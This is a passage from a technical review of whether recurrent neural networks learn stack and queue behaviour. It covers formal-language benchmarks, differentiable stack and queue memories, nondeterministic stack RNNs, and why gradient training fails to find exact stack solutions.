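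The other difference was in Cycle Navigation, a task in which the network follows moves around a circle of five positions. The earlier simple RNNs and LSTMs had computed the final position perfectly. In the new version, the string includes a proposed final position, and no network scored above about 93%. All three architectures had trouble rejecting strings with the right format but the wrong position. Larger networks, more training data and more edited strings did not solve the problem.

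No recurrent network achieved perfect accuracy on stack manipulation, reversal or copying with the longer validation strings, so the conclusion for stacks and queues did not change. However, the simple RNN and LSTM had best scores of 91% to 95% on stack manipulation and on the marked versions of reversal and copying, compared with 50% to 62% in the earlier study.

### High scores without a stack

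These scores are less impressive than they look, because a network could reach them without storing the string's contents. A valid marked reversal has exactly one marker and an odd length, and a finite automaton can check both. An automaton that checked only these properties would accept every valid string and reject almost every random one. Its mistakes would come from the edited strings, which make up a quarter of the test set.

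With a single edit, the automaton makes a mistake only if the edit changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which happens one time in six. Two edits can also cancel each other out, for example by inserting one bit and deleting another. Over all numbers of edits, the automaton would wrongly accept about 20% of the edited strings, or 5% of the test set, so it would score about 95%.

A machine with a counter could also check that the marker is exactly in the middle, and would score about 96.4% without comparing any bits. The same figures apply to marked copying, because its strings have the same format. A rougher calculation for stack manipulation gives about 93% for checking the format and 99% for also checking the height of the final stack.

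The table compares these figures with the best result from any of the 80 networks of each kind.

| Language | Format only | Format and count | Best simple RNN | Best LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked reversal | 95% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Marked copying | 95% | 96.4% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Stack manipulation | about 93% | about 99% | 93.3% | 98.7% |

The best simple RNNs scored about as well as a finite automaton, and the best LSTMs about as well as a counter machine, as the earlier results on counting would predict. Matching scores do not prove that the networks worked like these machines, but Butoi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined errors in binary addition. The simple RNN and LSTM misclassified only strings with the right format but the wrong sum.

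The LSTM's score of 98.7% on stack manipulation is therefore not good evidence that it learned a stack. The score was also an exception, since the ten runs with the same settings averaged 74.6%.

Another LSTM does seem to have compared the bits, but only in short strings. Butoi and colleagues trained it on marked reversal, with language modelling as an additional objective. It correctly classified 99.2% of unseen strings of up to 40 symbols, more than it could have by checking only the format and the marker's position. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% on the test set with strings of up to 500 symbols.

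## Networks given an explicit stack or queue

If simple RNNs and LSTMs fail at reversal and copying because they lack the right kind of memory, attaching that memory should fix the problem. Researchers have tested this by connecting a network, called the controller, to a stack or queue outside its hidden state. At each step, the controller receives the next input symbol and the item the memory returned at the previous step. It then outputs an item to store and instructions for the memory. The push and pop operations are built in, so the controller only has to learn when to use them.

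Backpropagation cannot directly train all-or-nothing operations, so the attached memories perform each operation to a degree. For example, a controller might push with a weight of 0.9 and pop with a weight of 0.1. Backpropagation can then calculate whether a slightly stronger push would lower the loss. Researchers call such a memory differentiable.

### A stack that blends its operations

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave the controller three weights that sum to 1, one each for push, pop and no-op, which leaves the stack as it is. Call the weights p, q and r, and let v be the new value, s[0] the top cell and s[i] the cell i places below it. The update is:

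new s[0] = p × v + q × old s[1] + r × old s[0]

new s[i] = p × old s[i−1] + q × old s[i+1] + r × old s[i]

If p is 1, every value moves down one place and v goes on top. If q is 1, every value moves up one place and the old top disappears. For weights in between, each cell holds the weighted average of the values that the three operations would have put there. Suppose the top three cells hold 1, 0 and 1, and the controller pushes a 0 with a weight of 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the other two operations. A push with a weight of 1 would leave 0 and 1 in the top two cells, but this one leaves 0.1 and 0.9. DuSell (2023), in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, calls this design a superposition stack. Delétang and colleagues used the same design in the Stack-RNN that reversed long strings perfectly in their experiments.

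Joulin and Mikolov usually gave a network ten stacks, with a single number in each cell. In their tests on formal languages, they removed the connections that carry an RNN's hidden state from one step to the next, so the stacks were the network's only memory.

The networks trained on an unbroken stream of strings from one language, with n below 20, and were tested with n up to 60. They had to predict each symbol that the preceding symbols determined, such as the second and later b's in a^n b^n and the a that starts the next string. The table gives the percentage of values of n that each network handled correctly. A score above 33.3% means the network handled some values of n larger than any in training.

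| Language | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack network | Stack network with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 23.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^2n | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 33.3 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

Rounding replaces the blended weights with a definite choice of operation at test time. On the last language, it raised the score from 43.3% to 100%, so the network had learned the right sequence of operations, and the blending had caused the errors on longer strings.

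These languages require only counting, which LSTMs can also learn. Joulin and Mikolov thought a finer search over settings would bring the LSTM to 100% on all five. In a more informative test, the networks read a string of symbols followed by an equals sign, then had to produce the string in reverse. With alphabets of two or three symbols, the stack network worked on strings longer than those in training, while the simple RNN and the LSTM did not.

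The networks sometimes learned solutions that a programmer might not expect. For a^n b^2n, one network with two stacks used the first to count the first n b's and the second to count the rest. It pushed an item onto both stacks for every a. When the b's began, it pushed a marker value of 0.56 onto the second stack, then values near 0 while the first stack emptied. Once the first stack was empty, the network began to pop the second. When 0.56 returned to the top, the network predicted that a new string would start.

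Another network learned to add binary numbers. It used one stack to track its position in the sum, others to store the digits of the two numbers, and one to hold the carry. Results varied widely between runs, with some networks adding long numbers perfectly and others fitting only the short ones.

### A stack and a queue with strengths

Grefenstette and colleagues objected that blending mixes information between levels of the stack and so compresses it. Their design keeps every vector the controller has pushed, in order and unaltered, and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1 for how much of it is still in the memory.

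Each step has a pop, a push and a read, in that order. A pop of size u removes a total strength of u, starting with the top item and moving down the list when an item runs out. A push of size d adds the new vector with strength d. The read then takes a total strength of 1 from the top downwards and returns the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by the amount taken from it. In symbols, where A_i stands for the total strength of all items above item i at the relevant moment:

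after the pop, s_i = max(0, old s_i − max(0, u − A_i))

amount read from item i = min(s_i, max(0, 1 − A_i))

The queue follows the same rules except that pops and reads start from the oldest item, so A_i becomes the total strength of the items older than item i. The table shows the three-step example that Grefenstette and colleagues give for the stack, and the same instructions applied to a queue. Strengths appear in the order v1, v2, v3.

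| Step | Instructions | Stack strengths | Stack returns | Queue strengths | Queue returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pop 0, push v1 at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 v1 | 0.8 | 0.8 v1 |
| 2 | Pop 0.1, push v2 at 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 v2 + 0.5 v1 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 v1 + 0.3 v2 |
| 3 | Pop 0.9, push v3 at 0.9 | 0.3, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 v3 + 0.1 v1 | 0, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 v2 + 0.7 v3 |

In the third step, the stack's pop of 0.9 uses up all 0.5 of v2 and takes the remaining 0.4 from v1, which drops from 0.7 to 0.3. v2 stays in the list with a strength of 0, so later reads skip it. The queue's pop uses up v1 first and takes the remaining 0.2 from v2. If every push and pop were exactly 0 or 1, the two memories would behave like an ordinary stack and queue.

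The memory has no weights to train, so training changes only the controller, a single-layer LSTM, and its connections to the memory. Grefenstette and colleagues also built a double-ended queue, which can push, pop and read at both ends.

### Copying needs a queue and reversal needs a stack

Grefenstette and colleagues gave these networks the same copying and reversal tasks as the plain LSTMs, with 8 to 64 symbols per string in training and 65 to 128 in the longer tests. The table gives the percentage of strings that each network copied or reversed without error. The table also includes the single-layer LSTM, which has the same form as the controller but no attached memory.

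| Network | Copying, training lengths | Copying, longer strings | Reversal, training lengths | Reversal, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer LSTM | 62 | 0 | 78 | 1 |
| 4-layer LSTM | 98 | 1 | 93 | 3 |
| 8-layer LSTM | 57 | 0 | 95 | 4 |
| LSTM with a stack | 89 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM with a queue | 100 | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| LSTM with a double-ended queue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The network with a stack reversed every long string and copied none, while the network with a queue did the opposite. This difference comes from the order in which the memories return items, not from their size. Both store one vector of 256 numbers per step, without limit, and the two networks have the same number of weights. The memories differ only in which end items leave from, so the stack returns items in the order needed for reversing and the queue returns them in the order needed for copying.

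The number of weights does not explain it either. With 256 units per layer, the network with a queue has about 670,000 weights, compared with 2.1 million in the four-layer LSTM.

The wrong memory may even have made learning harder. On strings of the lengths used in training, the LSTM with a queue reversed 44%, compared with 78% for the single-layer LSTM with no attached memory. On the longer copying test, the LSTM with a stack copied an average of 22% of each string before its first error, compared with 38% for the single-layer LSTM. In principle, the controller could have ignored the unsuitable memory and held the string in its own state, which has more than enough room, but it did not learn to do so in training.

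The same design, with a double-ended queue, solved both tasks without instructions on whether to take items from the front or the back. This shows that the controller can learn which end to use.

Plain LSTMs sometimes handled longer strings well. In one task, the network had to reorder subject-verb-object sentences, some with relative clauses, so that the verb came last. The eight-layer LSTM got 98% right at both the training and the longer lengths. Grefenstette and colleagues attribute this to the many short-range dependencies in the data, which an LSTM can exploit without storing the whole sentence.

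### Why a network may not learn to use its memory

Even with the right memory attached, a network's success depended at first on its random starting weights. Grefenstette and colleagues had to restart training repeatedly until a network began to behave like a stack. They traced the problem to controllers that initially popped more strongly than they pushed.

Suppose such a controller pushes a vector with strength 0.5 and pops 0.7 at the next step. The vector disappears after a single read. To reverse the sequence, the controller would have to keep the vector until much later, but no later read involves it, so the loss gives no direct information about whether a stronger push would have helped. The gradient can only flow back through the controller's hidden state, where it may vanish. The pop receives no gradient at all, because a slightly smaller or larger pop, such as 0.69 or 0.71, would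 also have emptied the stack and left the output unchanged.

Gradients are more useful when the controller pops too little than when it pops too much. Items stay on the stack and contribute to later reads, so the loss depends on both the push that added them and each pop that left them there. The gradient can also pass through the stored vectors without shrinking, because the memory never changes them.

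Grefenstette and colleagues fixed this by starting the bias of the pop signal, a constant added before the sigmoid, at −1. If all other terms are zero, the first pops have a size of about 0.27 and the first pushes 0.5, so items accumulate. In tests on short sequences, the controller then learned the intended behaviour from every starting point they tried.

DuSell points out that even with the fix, the maximum and minimum operations in the stack's equations can make the gradient zero in other states, and that training can still get stuck and need restarts.

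A controller with a good memory of its own may also leave the stack unused. *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* compares two controllers on reversal, using strings that averaged 10 bits in training and 20 in testing. One was an LSTM with ten units. The other was a single linear layer, which carries nothing from one step to the next and so depends entirely on the stack. The linear controller had a median accuracy of 100% on the longer strings, although at least one of its ten runs did no better than guessing. The LSTM reached 71.0% with the stack and 68.6% without it. In the network examined in detail, the LSTM pushed and popped at the same rate throughout, which suggests it relied on its hidden state.

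The length of the training strings may explain why this LSTM ignored its stack while those of Grefenstette and colleagues did not. A ten-unit LSTM can nearly solve the task without a stack when the strings carry about 10 bits, but a string of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 128 carries 448 bits. Learning to store that much in the hidden state is hard, so using the stack helps more.

On bracket prediction, even the linear controller learned to do without a true stack. Its median accuracy was 97.0% on the training task and 80.3% on longer, deeper strings, but the network examined in detail never popped and used the top of the stack as a scratchpad. Pushing without popping adds little computational power if only the newest items are visible, because the items beneath them can never be read again. Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, proves a version of this for transformers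 with finite precision. If such a model can read only a fixed number of recent blocks and can only add new ones, it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, however much text it stores. If it can also delete the newest block, making the previous one visible again, the store becomes a stack.

### Errors that build up over long inputs

Soft operations cause a second problem, which appears only on long inputs. If the controller gives the correct operation a weight of 0.99 at every step, the stack produced by the correct sequence makes up 0.99^40, or 67%, of a superposition stack after 40 steps, and 30% after 120 steps. The rest is a mixture of stacks produced by sequences with at least one wrong operation. Rounding removes this problem as long as the correct operation always has the largest weight, which explains the gain that Joulin and Mikolov saw.

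The stack with strengths drifts in a different way. If the controller pushes each symbol with strength 0.98 and pops with strength 0.99, every pop removes 0.01 too much. After 50 pops, the stack is half a symbol ahead and returns a roughly equal mixture of two symbols. Weiss and colleagues' inaccurate counter also fails because small errors accumulate. The networks of Grefenstette and colleagues reversed strings of up to 128 symbols without error, so either their pushes and pops matched to within about 0.004 or the controller corrected for the difference.

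Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Long Grammatical Sequences Using Recurrent Networks*, changed the training and the update rule to make stack networks more stable. They started from Joulin and Mikolov's stack and made several changes:

- They fed the top of the stack into the controller's old hidden state before each update.
- They added random noise to the hidden state, so that the network could not depend on tiny differences.
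- After repeated no-ops, the controller kept its old hidden state instead of computing a new one.
- They included invalid training strings that differed from valid ones by only a few symbols.

At every step, the networks predicted both the next symbol and whether the string was valid. On Dyck-2, with test strings of up to 102 symbols, the LSTM averaged 1% over ten runs, Joulin and Mikolov's design averaged 70%, and the improved design averaged 99.99%. Without the noise, the improved network still averaged 97.58%, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

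The LSTM's 1% presumably reflects a stricter standard than one correct answer per string, because the test set included invalid strings and a network that rejected everything would get all of those right. The score is therefore not comparable with ordinary recognition accuracy. Comparing the two stack designs is more informative. The older design's best run scored 99.95%, almost as high as the improved network's average, so the improvement was mainly that training succeeded more reliably.

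DuSell cites a 2020 proof by Stogin and colleagues that one soft-stack model, a variant of the superposition stack network, can reproduce any deterministic pushdown automaton that takes one step per symbol. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, the proof does not show that training will find the weights.

### When one stack is not enough

Even with a perfect stack, a network cannot recognise some languages if its controller must choose a single operation at each step. One example is the language of strings followed by their own reversal, with no marker in the middle. If the machine has read 0, 1 and the next symbol is 1, it cannot yet tell whether that symbol belongs to the first half and should be pushed, or begins the second half, in which case the machine should pop the matching 1.

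A nondeterministic pushdown automaton follows every possible sequence of moves and accepts the string if at least one ends in an accepting configuration. The table shows the possible stacks, from bottom to top, as the automaton reads 0110.

| Symbol read | Stack if the first half continues | Stack if the second half has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 0 1 | impossible |
| 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 |
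| 0 | 0 1 1 0 | empty |

The empty stack at the end means the string is a valid reversal. The other possibility can't be ruled out yet, because the string might continue.

A superposition stack also combines the results of several operations, but it averages them into one set of cells. If a stack with a 0 on top and a stack with a 1 on top each get half the weight, the top cell holds 0.5, and later steps cannot separate the two. The superposition stack also applies the same push and pop weights to every possible stack, so it cannot push onto one and pop from another.

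DuSell and David Chiang designed a differentiable stack that simulates a pushdown automaton with a few states and stack symbols, and keeps different possible sequences of moves separate. At each step, the controller outputs a weight for every possible move, and the weight can depend on the automaton's current state and top stack symbol. The memory returns the probability of each combination of state and top symbol, based on every possible sequence of moves so far.

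The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the input, so listing them all would be impractical. DuSell and Chiang instead use an algorithm that Bernard Lang published in 1974. Many of the possible stacks share their lower parts, so the algorithm stores each shared part once and links the different tops to it. Its running time grows with the cube of the input length and its memory use with the square, so doubling the length multiplies the running time by about eight.

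A nondeterministic stack may also help training on languages that need only one stack, because it gives some weight to every sequence of operations and training can increase the weight of the right one. DuSell compares this with recognising handwritten digits, where a network gives some probability to all ten digits and so can learn from the correct one. An ordinary differentiable stack has only one version of its contents, and its gradients come from that version alone.

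### What the nondeterministic stack can do

DuSell and Chiang (2022), in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, proved that networks with this stack can recognise every context-free language, using one step per symbol and one more for the end of the string. The proof allows some weights to be infinite, so that the controller can give a move a probability of exactly zero.

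They also proved that the networks can recognise any set of strings defined by several context-free conditions at once. In a^n b^n c^n, for example, one condition matches the a's with the b's and the other matches the b's with the c's. The nondeterministic stack can follow an automaton for each condition as a separate possibility, and the controller then checks that all of them have succeeded.

In experiments, this extra power let a stack network learn a form of copying. DuSell and Chiang trained language models on 10,000 strings, each consisting of random bits, a marker and the same bits again. The training strings had 40 to 80 symbols, and the test strings had up to 100. All the models had an LSTM controller with 20 units, and DuSell and Chiang used the best of ten runs. Only the network with the nondeterministic stack learned to predict the second half of the strings. Networks with superposition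 stacks failed, even when the controller had three of them.

The task became easier when the strings contained the bits, then their reversal, then the bits again, with markers between the parts. The network with three superposition stacks succeeded as well, because the middle part gave it time to move the symbols from one stack to another. The nondeterministic network also learned this task but did not generalise well to lengths outside the training range. No network learned to predict a repeated string without a marker.

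The nondeterministic network can also store more kinds of symbols than it has stack symbols. With only three stack symbols, it learned to reverse strings over an alphabet of 200 symbols by encoding each input symbol in the probabilities of the different possible stacks. This encoding makes the memory's contents harder to interpret. The result is consistent with Delétang and colleagues' finding that a nondeterministic stack cut down to a single cell could still solve a task involving repeated strings. DuSell and Chiang later attached a vector to each stack symbol, which increases capacity with fewer computational resources and improved results on bracket languages.

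A queue is still the simpler way to copy a sequence. The queue of Grefenstette and colleagues, which stores each symbol in its own slot, returned every symbol correctly on sequences up to twice as long as the longest in training, although the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

### Language models with stacks

Since sentences contain nested phrases, a stack might also help networks to model natural language, but the early evidence was modest. Joulin and Mikolov compared networks by their perplexity on news text. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better. With 100 hidden units each, their stack network scored 118, the simple RNN 129 and the LSTM 115. The stack network had learned to keep a fading record of recent words rather than use its stacks to track nested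 phrases.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tested whether stacks lead models to prefer grammatical rules based on sentence structure over rules based on word order. One task was to turn statements into questions. In "the dog will bark", "will" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main one, so moving either to the front gives the right question. This was true of all the training questions. The final test used sentences such as "the dog that can swim will bark", where the main auxiliary, "will", should move instead of the first, "can".

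A transformer with a nondeterministic stack produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, compared with typically 0% for models in earlier work. The stack therefore changed which rule the transformer tended to learn, although the transformer still got most sentences wrong.

The simple RNNs and LSTMs, with or without a stack, failed even on test sentences that resembled the training data. DuSell and Cotterell think this is because a hidden state of constant size makes it hard to copy parts of the input to the output. An attached stack does not directly solve that problem, because the question repeats most of the words in their original order and a stack returns them in reverse. The nondeterministic stack could in principle have helped, given its success at copying bits, but it did not do so here.

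A delay in reading the stack may add to the difficulty. In the usual design, the controller sends instructions to the stack at one step and receives the result at the next, so each prediction depends on an out-of-date stack. DuSell and Cotterell added a direct connection from the stack to the output, which improved some results for recurrent networks but did not help consistently.

Crossing dependencies are a harder test for stacks because they follow the order of a queue. In Swiss German, a clause meaning "we helped Hans paint the house" can put all its nouns before its verbs, with the nouns in the same order as the verbs they belong to. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, built 32 artificial languages that contain such clauses and differ in word order. They trained models of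 about 200,000 weights on sentences of three to eight words, then tested them on longer sentences and more complicated crossing patterns. The table gives the average perplexity over seven test sets.

| Base network | No stack | Superposition stack | Nondeterministic stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 382.8 | 285.5 | 343.8 |
| LSTM | 344.3 | 482.4 | 554.0 |
| Transformer | 315.7 | 321.5 | 346.8 |

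All nine models had a perplexity between 33 and 35 on new sentences of the same lengths as those in training, so the differences between the models come from longer and more complicated sentences. A superposition stack helped the simple RNN, which then had the best average of the nine. Both stacks made the LSTM worse, and neither improved the transformer's average.

The averages give most weight to the hardest test sets, where perplexities run into the hundreds. On sentences of nine or ten words, the plain LSTM had the lowest perplexity, 72.7, compared with 88.3 for the simple RNN with a superposition stack. Results also varied greatly between runs, especially with nondeterministic stacks. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that a more limited memory may guide learning towards better rules, but they acknowledge that unstable training could explain the more powerful stack's poor results. None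 of the models had a queue, whose first-in, first-out order matches crossing dependencies.

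## Why training does not find a stack or queue

Some weights produce stack behaviour, and networks of ordinary size can store the strings used in the tests, so the failures must come from training. Researchers have offered several explanations. A stack may need more exact weights than training produces. The gradient may vanish or explode as it passes from a pop back to the push it depends on. Many rules also fit short training strings, and the usual loss does not favour the one that works at every length.

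### Each pop magnifies earlier errors

A pop has to undo a push exactly. In Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 stack, a pop multiplies the stored number x by 4, along with any error that x already contains. If each pop also adds a new error of 0.001, the total error after n pops is:

0.001 × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(n−1)) = 0.001 × (4^n − 1)/3

The value of x is below 0.5 when the top bit is 0 and at least 0.75 when it is 1. A network that compares x with the midpoint, 0.625, therefore reads the bit correctly as long as the error is smaller than 1/8. The total passes that margin at the fifth pop:

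| Number of pops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.341 |

For ten pops, the error in each must be below about 0.0000004, and for twenty it must be below about 3 × 10^−13, which is much smaller than the smallest difference a 32-bit number close to 1 can represent.

Networks that learn to count face a similar requirement. In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, Bodén and Blair (2003) trained 1,200 recurrent networks to predict a^n b^n with n up to 10, and about 150 succeeded. Each network had two state units and could multiply its state by its input, which a simple RNN cannot do. In most of the successful networks, each a moved the state closer to a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Each b then moved the state away from another fixed point, so the distance recorded the count.

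In a sample of 60 of these networks, each a multiplied the distance by 0.68 on average and each b multiplied it by 1.42. The b's undo the a's only if the product of the two factors is 1, and the average product was 0.96. With a product of exactly 0.96, the distance after nine a's and nine b's would be too small by a factor of 1.44, which is about the effect of one b. This estimate is rough because the factors describe movement close to the fixed points and varied between networks, but a mismatch of 4% is enough to matter at the lengths used in training.

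The magnification comes from storing all the symbols in one number. The construction by Hewitt and colleagues avoids it by keeping each symbol in its own slot. The need for exactness therefore explains the failures only if training leads networks towards the one-number layout. Experiments by Kirov and Frank suggest that simple RNNs do learn something like it.

### The signal between a push and its pop

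Suppose a network pushes a symbol at step t, and the loss L depends on that symbol only at a later step T. Backpropagation through time calculates the effect of the earlier state on the loss as a product of derivatives:

∂L/∂h_t = ∂L/∂h_T × J_T × J_(T−1) × … × J_(t+1)

The matrix J_k describes how a small change in h_(k−1) changes h_k. In a simple RNN, it is U scaled by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − h_k². In a single-unit network with U = 1 and a state of 0.5 at every step, each factor is 0.75, and the product of 40 factors is about 0.00001. If each factor were 1.25, the product would be about 7,500.

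In the base-4 stack, each push contributes a factor of 1/4 and each pop a factor of 4. When a symbol returns to the top, equal numbers of pushes and pops have followed it, so the product is 1 and the signal arrives at full strength. But this balance exists only once the weights are right. If pops multiplied x by 3 instead of 4, 20 pushes and 20 pops would reduce the signal to 0.3% of its original size, and if they multiplied it by 5, the signal would grow 87-fold.

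Even with the right weights, the derivative across a run of 20 pops is 4^20, or about a trillion. The pops magnify an error by the same factor, so the need for exactness and the exploding gradient are closely related in this kind of stack. A tiny change in a weight can completely change the last few outputs.

Some experiments confirm that training results depend on how far back the gradient reaches. In informal tests, Kirov and Frank trained simple RNNs with Elman's original procedure, which does not carry errors back to earlier steps. These networks did not reach the target accuracy in the time allowed, but networks trained with a form of backpropagation through time did. Bodén and Blair's best settings carried errors back ten steps, and 40 of 200 networks succeeded. One solution that generalised poorly appeared only when errors went back three steps.

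But fading gradients cannot be the whole explanation. The LSTM's gates reduce this problem, yet LSTMs did no better than simple RNNs on reversal in Delétang and colleagues' experiments. Grefenstette and colleagues' best LSTM for reversal learned to link inputs and outputs more than 100 steps apart at the training lengths, but it also failed on longer strings.

### Few partial solutions to build on

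Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it works best when a partly correct solution already lowers the loss. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) found that whether partial solutions help can matter more than the size of the network or the distance the signal has to travel. In each experiment, they trained LSTMs to read word sequences of one fixed length and then name the middle word. The network had to remember only one word from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is about 13 bits.

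The training data varied, but the test data was always random sequences of the 100 rarest words. The table gives the longest sequences that an LSTM with 50 hidden units handled with little or no error.

| Training data | Longest sequence |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 10 |
| Newspaper text with its words shuffled | 20 |
| Newspaper text cut into chunks of 5 or 10 words and shuffled | 40 |
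| Newspaper text cut into chunks of 50 words and shuffled | 60 |
| Newspaper text in its original order | 160 |

With more hidden units, LSTMs trained on newspaper text in its original order succeeded at 300 words, the longest length in the study. LSTMs trained on equally likely words did not succeed beyond 10 words, even with 800 units. The architecture and the distance between the word and the answer were the same, so neither capacity nor vanishing gradients can explain the difference.

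Liu and colleagues suggest that real text gives the network approximate ways to lower the loss, such as counting frequent words or phrases, before it has learned to remember the right word. When all words are equally likely, only memorisation lowers the loss. In one LSTM trained on real text, accuracy on similar text rose before accuracy on the rare words, which fits this account. They leave the reason open, and they tested each network only at the length it was trained on.

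Most tests of stacks and queues use random symbols, so a network gets little credit for a partial solution. It gets some when reversing a string, because it can get the first few output symbols right by remembering only the most recent inputs. Copying starts with the oldest symbol, so the network has to remember that symbol until the end of the string before it gets anything right.

A full stack may be an especially hard target for a gradual search. Lan and colleagues (2021) hand-built a 23-unit network for Dyck-2. It stores the open brackets as the base-3 digits of a whole number. A push multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 for a round bracket or 1 for a square one. A pop divides the number by 3 and drops the remainder, which gives the type of the top bracket. For example, ( [ is stored as 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, for the square bracket, and a result of 2,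 for the round one beneath it.

They then ran their evolutionary search, which minimises the combined description length of the network and the data, on 20,000 training strings. The search found a network that kept the probability of invalid symbols close to zero at 99.3% of steps, compared with 89.0% for the best ordinary RNN. Its total description length was 148,497 bits, longer than the hand-built stack's 147,804. The stack therefore scored better on the search's objective, but the search failed to find it.

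Lan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The search may have needed more computing power or better settings. Alternatively, a stack may work only when all its parts are in place, so that successive improvements to the network lead away from it. By contrast, a counter that drifts slightly still gets short strings right.

### Many rules fit short strings

Suppose the training strings have at most 40 symbols. A network that can reverse only strings of up to that length gives the same outputs on them as a network with an unlimited stack. If their probabilities also match, the two networks have the same loss. Whether training finds the first or the second then depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the task.

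Training a network to predict where a string ends can greatly affect how well it handles longer strings. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on strings with two bracket types and a fixed maximum depth. Some networks had to predict a special symbol at the end of each string, as language models usually do, and the others never saw that symbol. All of them closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. The researchers tested them on strings about ten times as long. A prediction counted as correct if the right closing bracket received more than 80% of the probability the network gave to all closing brackets. The table shows the median score over five runs.

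| Maximum depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | With end symbol | Without end symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The hidden states formed clusters that corresponded to the possible contents of the stack, whether or not the network predicted the end of the string. In networks that did, the states also moved across each cluster as the string went on, which recorded the position in the string. Knowing the position lowers the training loss because all the training strings end within a narrow range of lengths. On longer strings, these states moved past the edges of the clusters, where Newman and colleagues think the updates stopped working properly.

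In this experiment, the loss rewarded tracking position, a strategy that did not extend to longer strings. The experiment is also evidence that LSTMs can maintain a shallow stack for thousands of steps when the task does not reward tracking position. The depth never exceeded eight, so the experiment does not show whether they can maintain deeper stacks.

### Starting from a correct network

El-Naggar's ReLU counter started with exact weights but lost them during further training, which would not have happened if the loss favoured correct rules. A 2024 study by Lan and colleagues helps to explain why. They built an LSTM for a^n b^n by hand, explored the regions of weight space around it and around their best trained network, and recorded the lowest value of each objective in each region.

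| Objective | Around the hand-built network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the standard loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of weights | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The standard loss was the same to three digits, even though the trained network was wrong for every large n. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached a slightly lower loss of 0.357 but did worse on long strings.

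Engineers add penalties on large weights to prevent overfitting, but here the penalties strongly favoured the wrong network. The hand-built LSTM sets its gates with weights of 127 and 254, which incur a large penalty for their size even though they are short to write down. The comparison covers only a two-dimensional slice of weight space around each network, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a correct network with a lower penalised loss could exist elsewhere.

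All of this evidence concerns counting. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the test to a stack. They started an evolutionary search from the hand-built Dyck-2 network, changing only its weights. They compared the resulting losses with the optimum, the loss of a network that assigns every symbol its true probability.

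| Objective | Training loss compared with optimum | Test loss compared with optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of weights | −2.7% | +2.8% |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights | −3.1% | +11.2% |
| Cross-entropy with no penalty on weights | −4.3% | +19.5% |

A training loss below the optimum means that the network has fitted chance patterns in the training sample, such as an arrangement of brackets that happened to be common. The last three networks did this, and each ended up assigning zero probability to at least one symbol that appeared in the test strings. Only the network trained with description length kept its original performance.

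When the search could also change the network's structure, minimizing description length produced a smaller network (327 bits instead of 579), but its test loss was 2% above the optimum. Abudy and colleagues treat any test loss above the optimum as a sign of a flawed solution, so by their standard this objective did not fully preserve the stack either.

The test strings for Dyck-2 had at most ten brackets, so these results show how accurate the network's probabilities are, not how it behaves on deep or long strings. The hand-built stack also uses rounding and remainders, which gradient descent cannot handle, so Abudy and colleagues could test gradient descent only on three counting languages. Without a penalty on the weights, it moved the networks only slightly. On Dyck-1, the test loss rose from 0.8% to 1.0% above the optimum, compared with 5.0% when they penalised the size of the weights.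 No such experiment has yet shown that gradient descent would move a network away from a correct stack, though the results on counters make it likely.

### What simple RNNs learn instead

In *Processing of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, Kirov and Frank studied simple RNNs trained to store short strings. The networks had 20 hidden units and read strings of 1 to 9 bits, with shorter strings more common. Then, at each step, a cue signalled whether to return the next bit from the front, as a queue does, or from the back, as a stack does. Some networks learned only one of these tasks, and others learned both.

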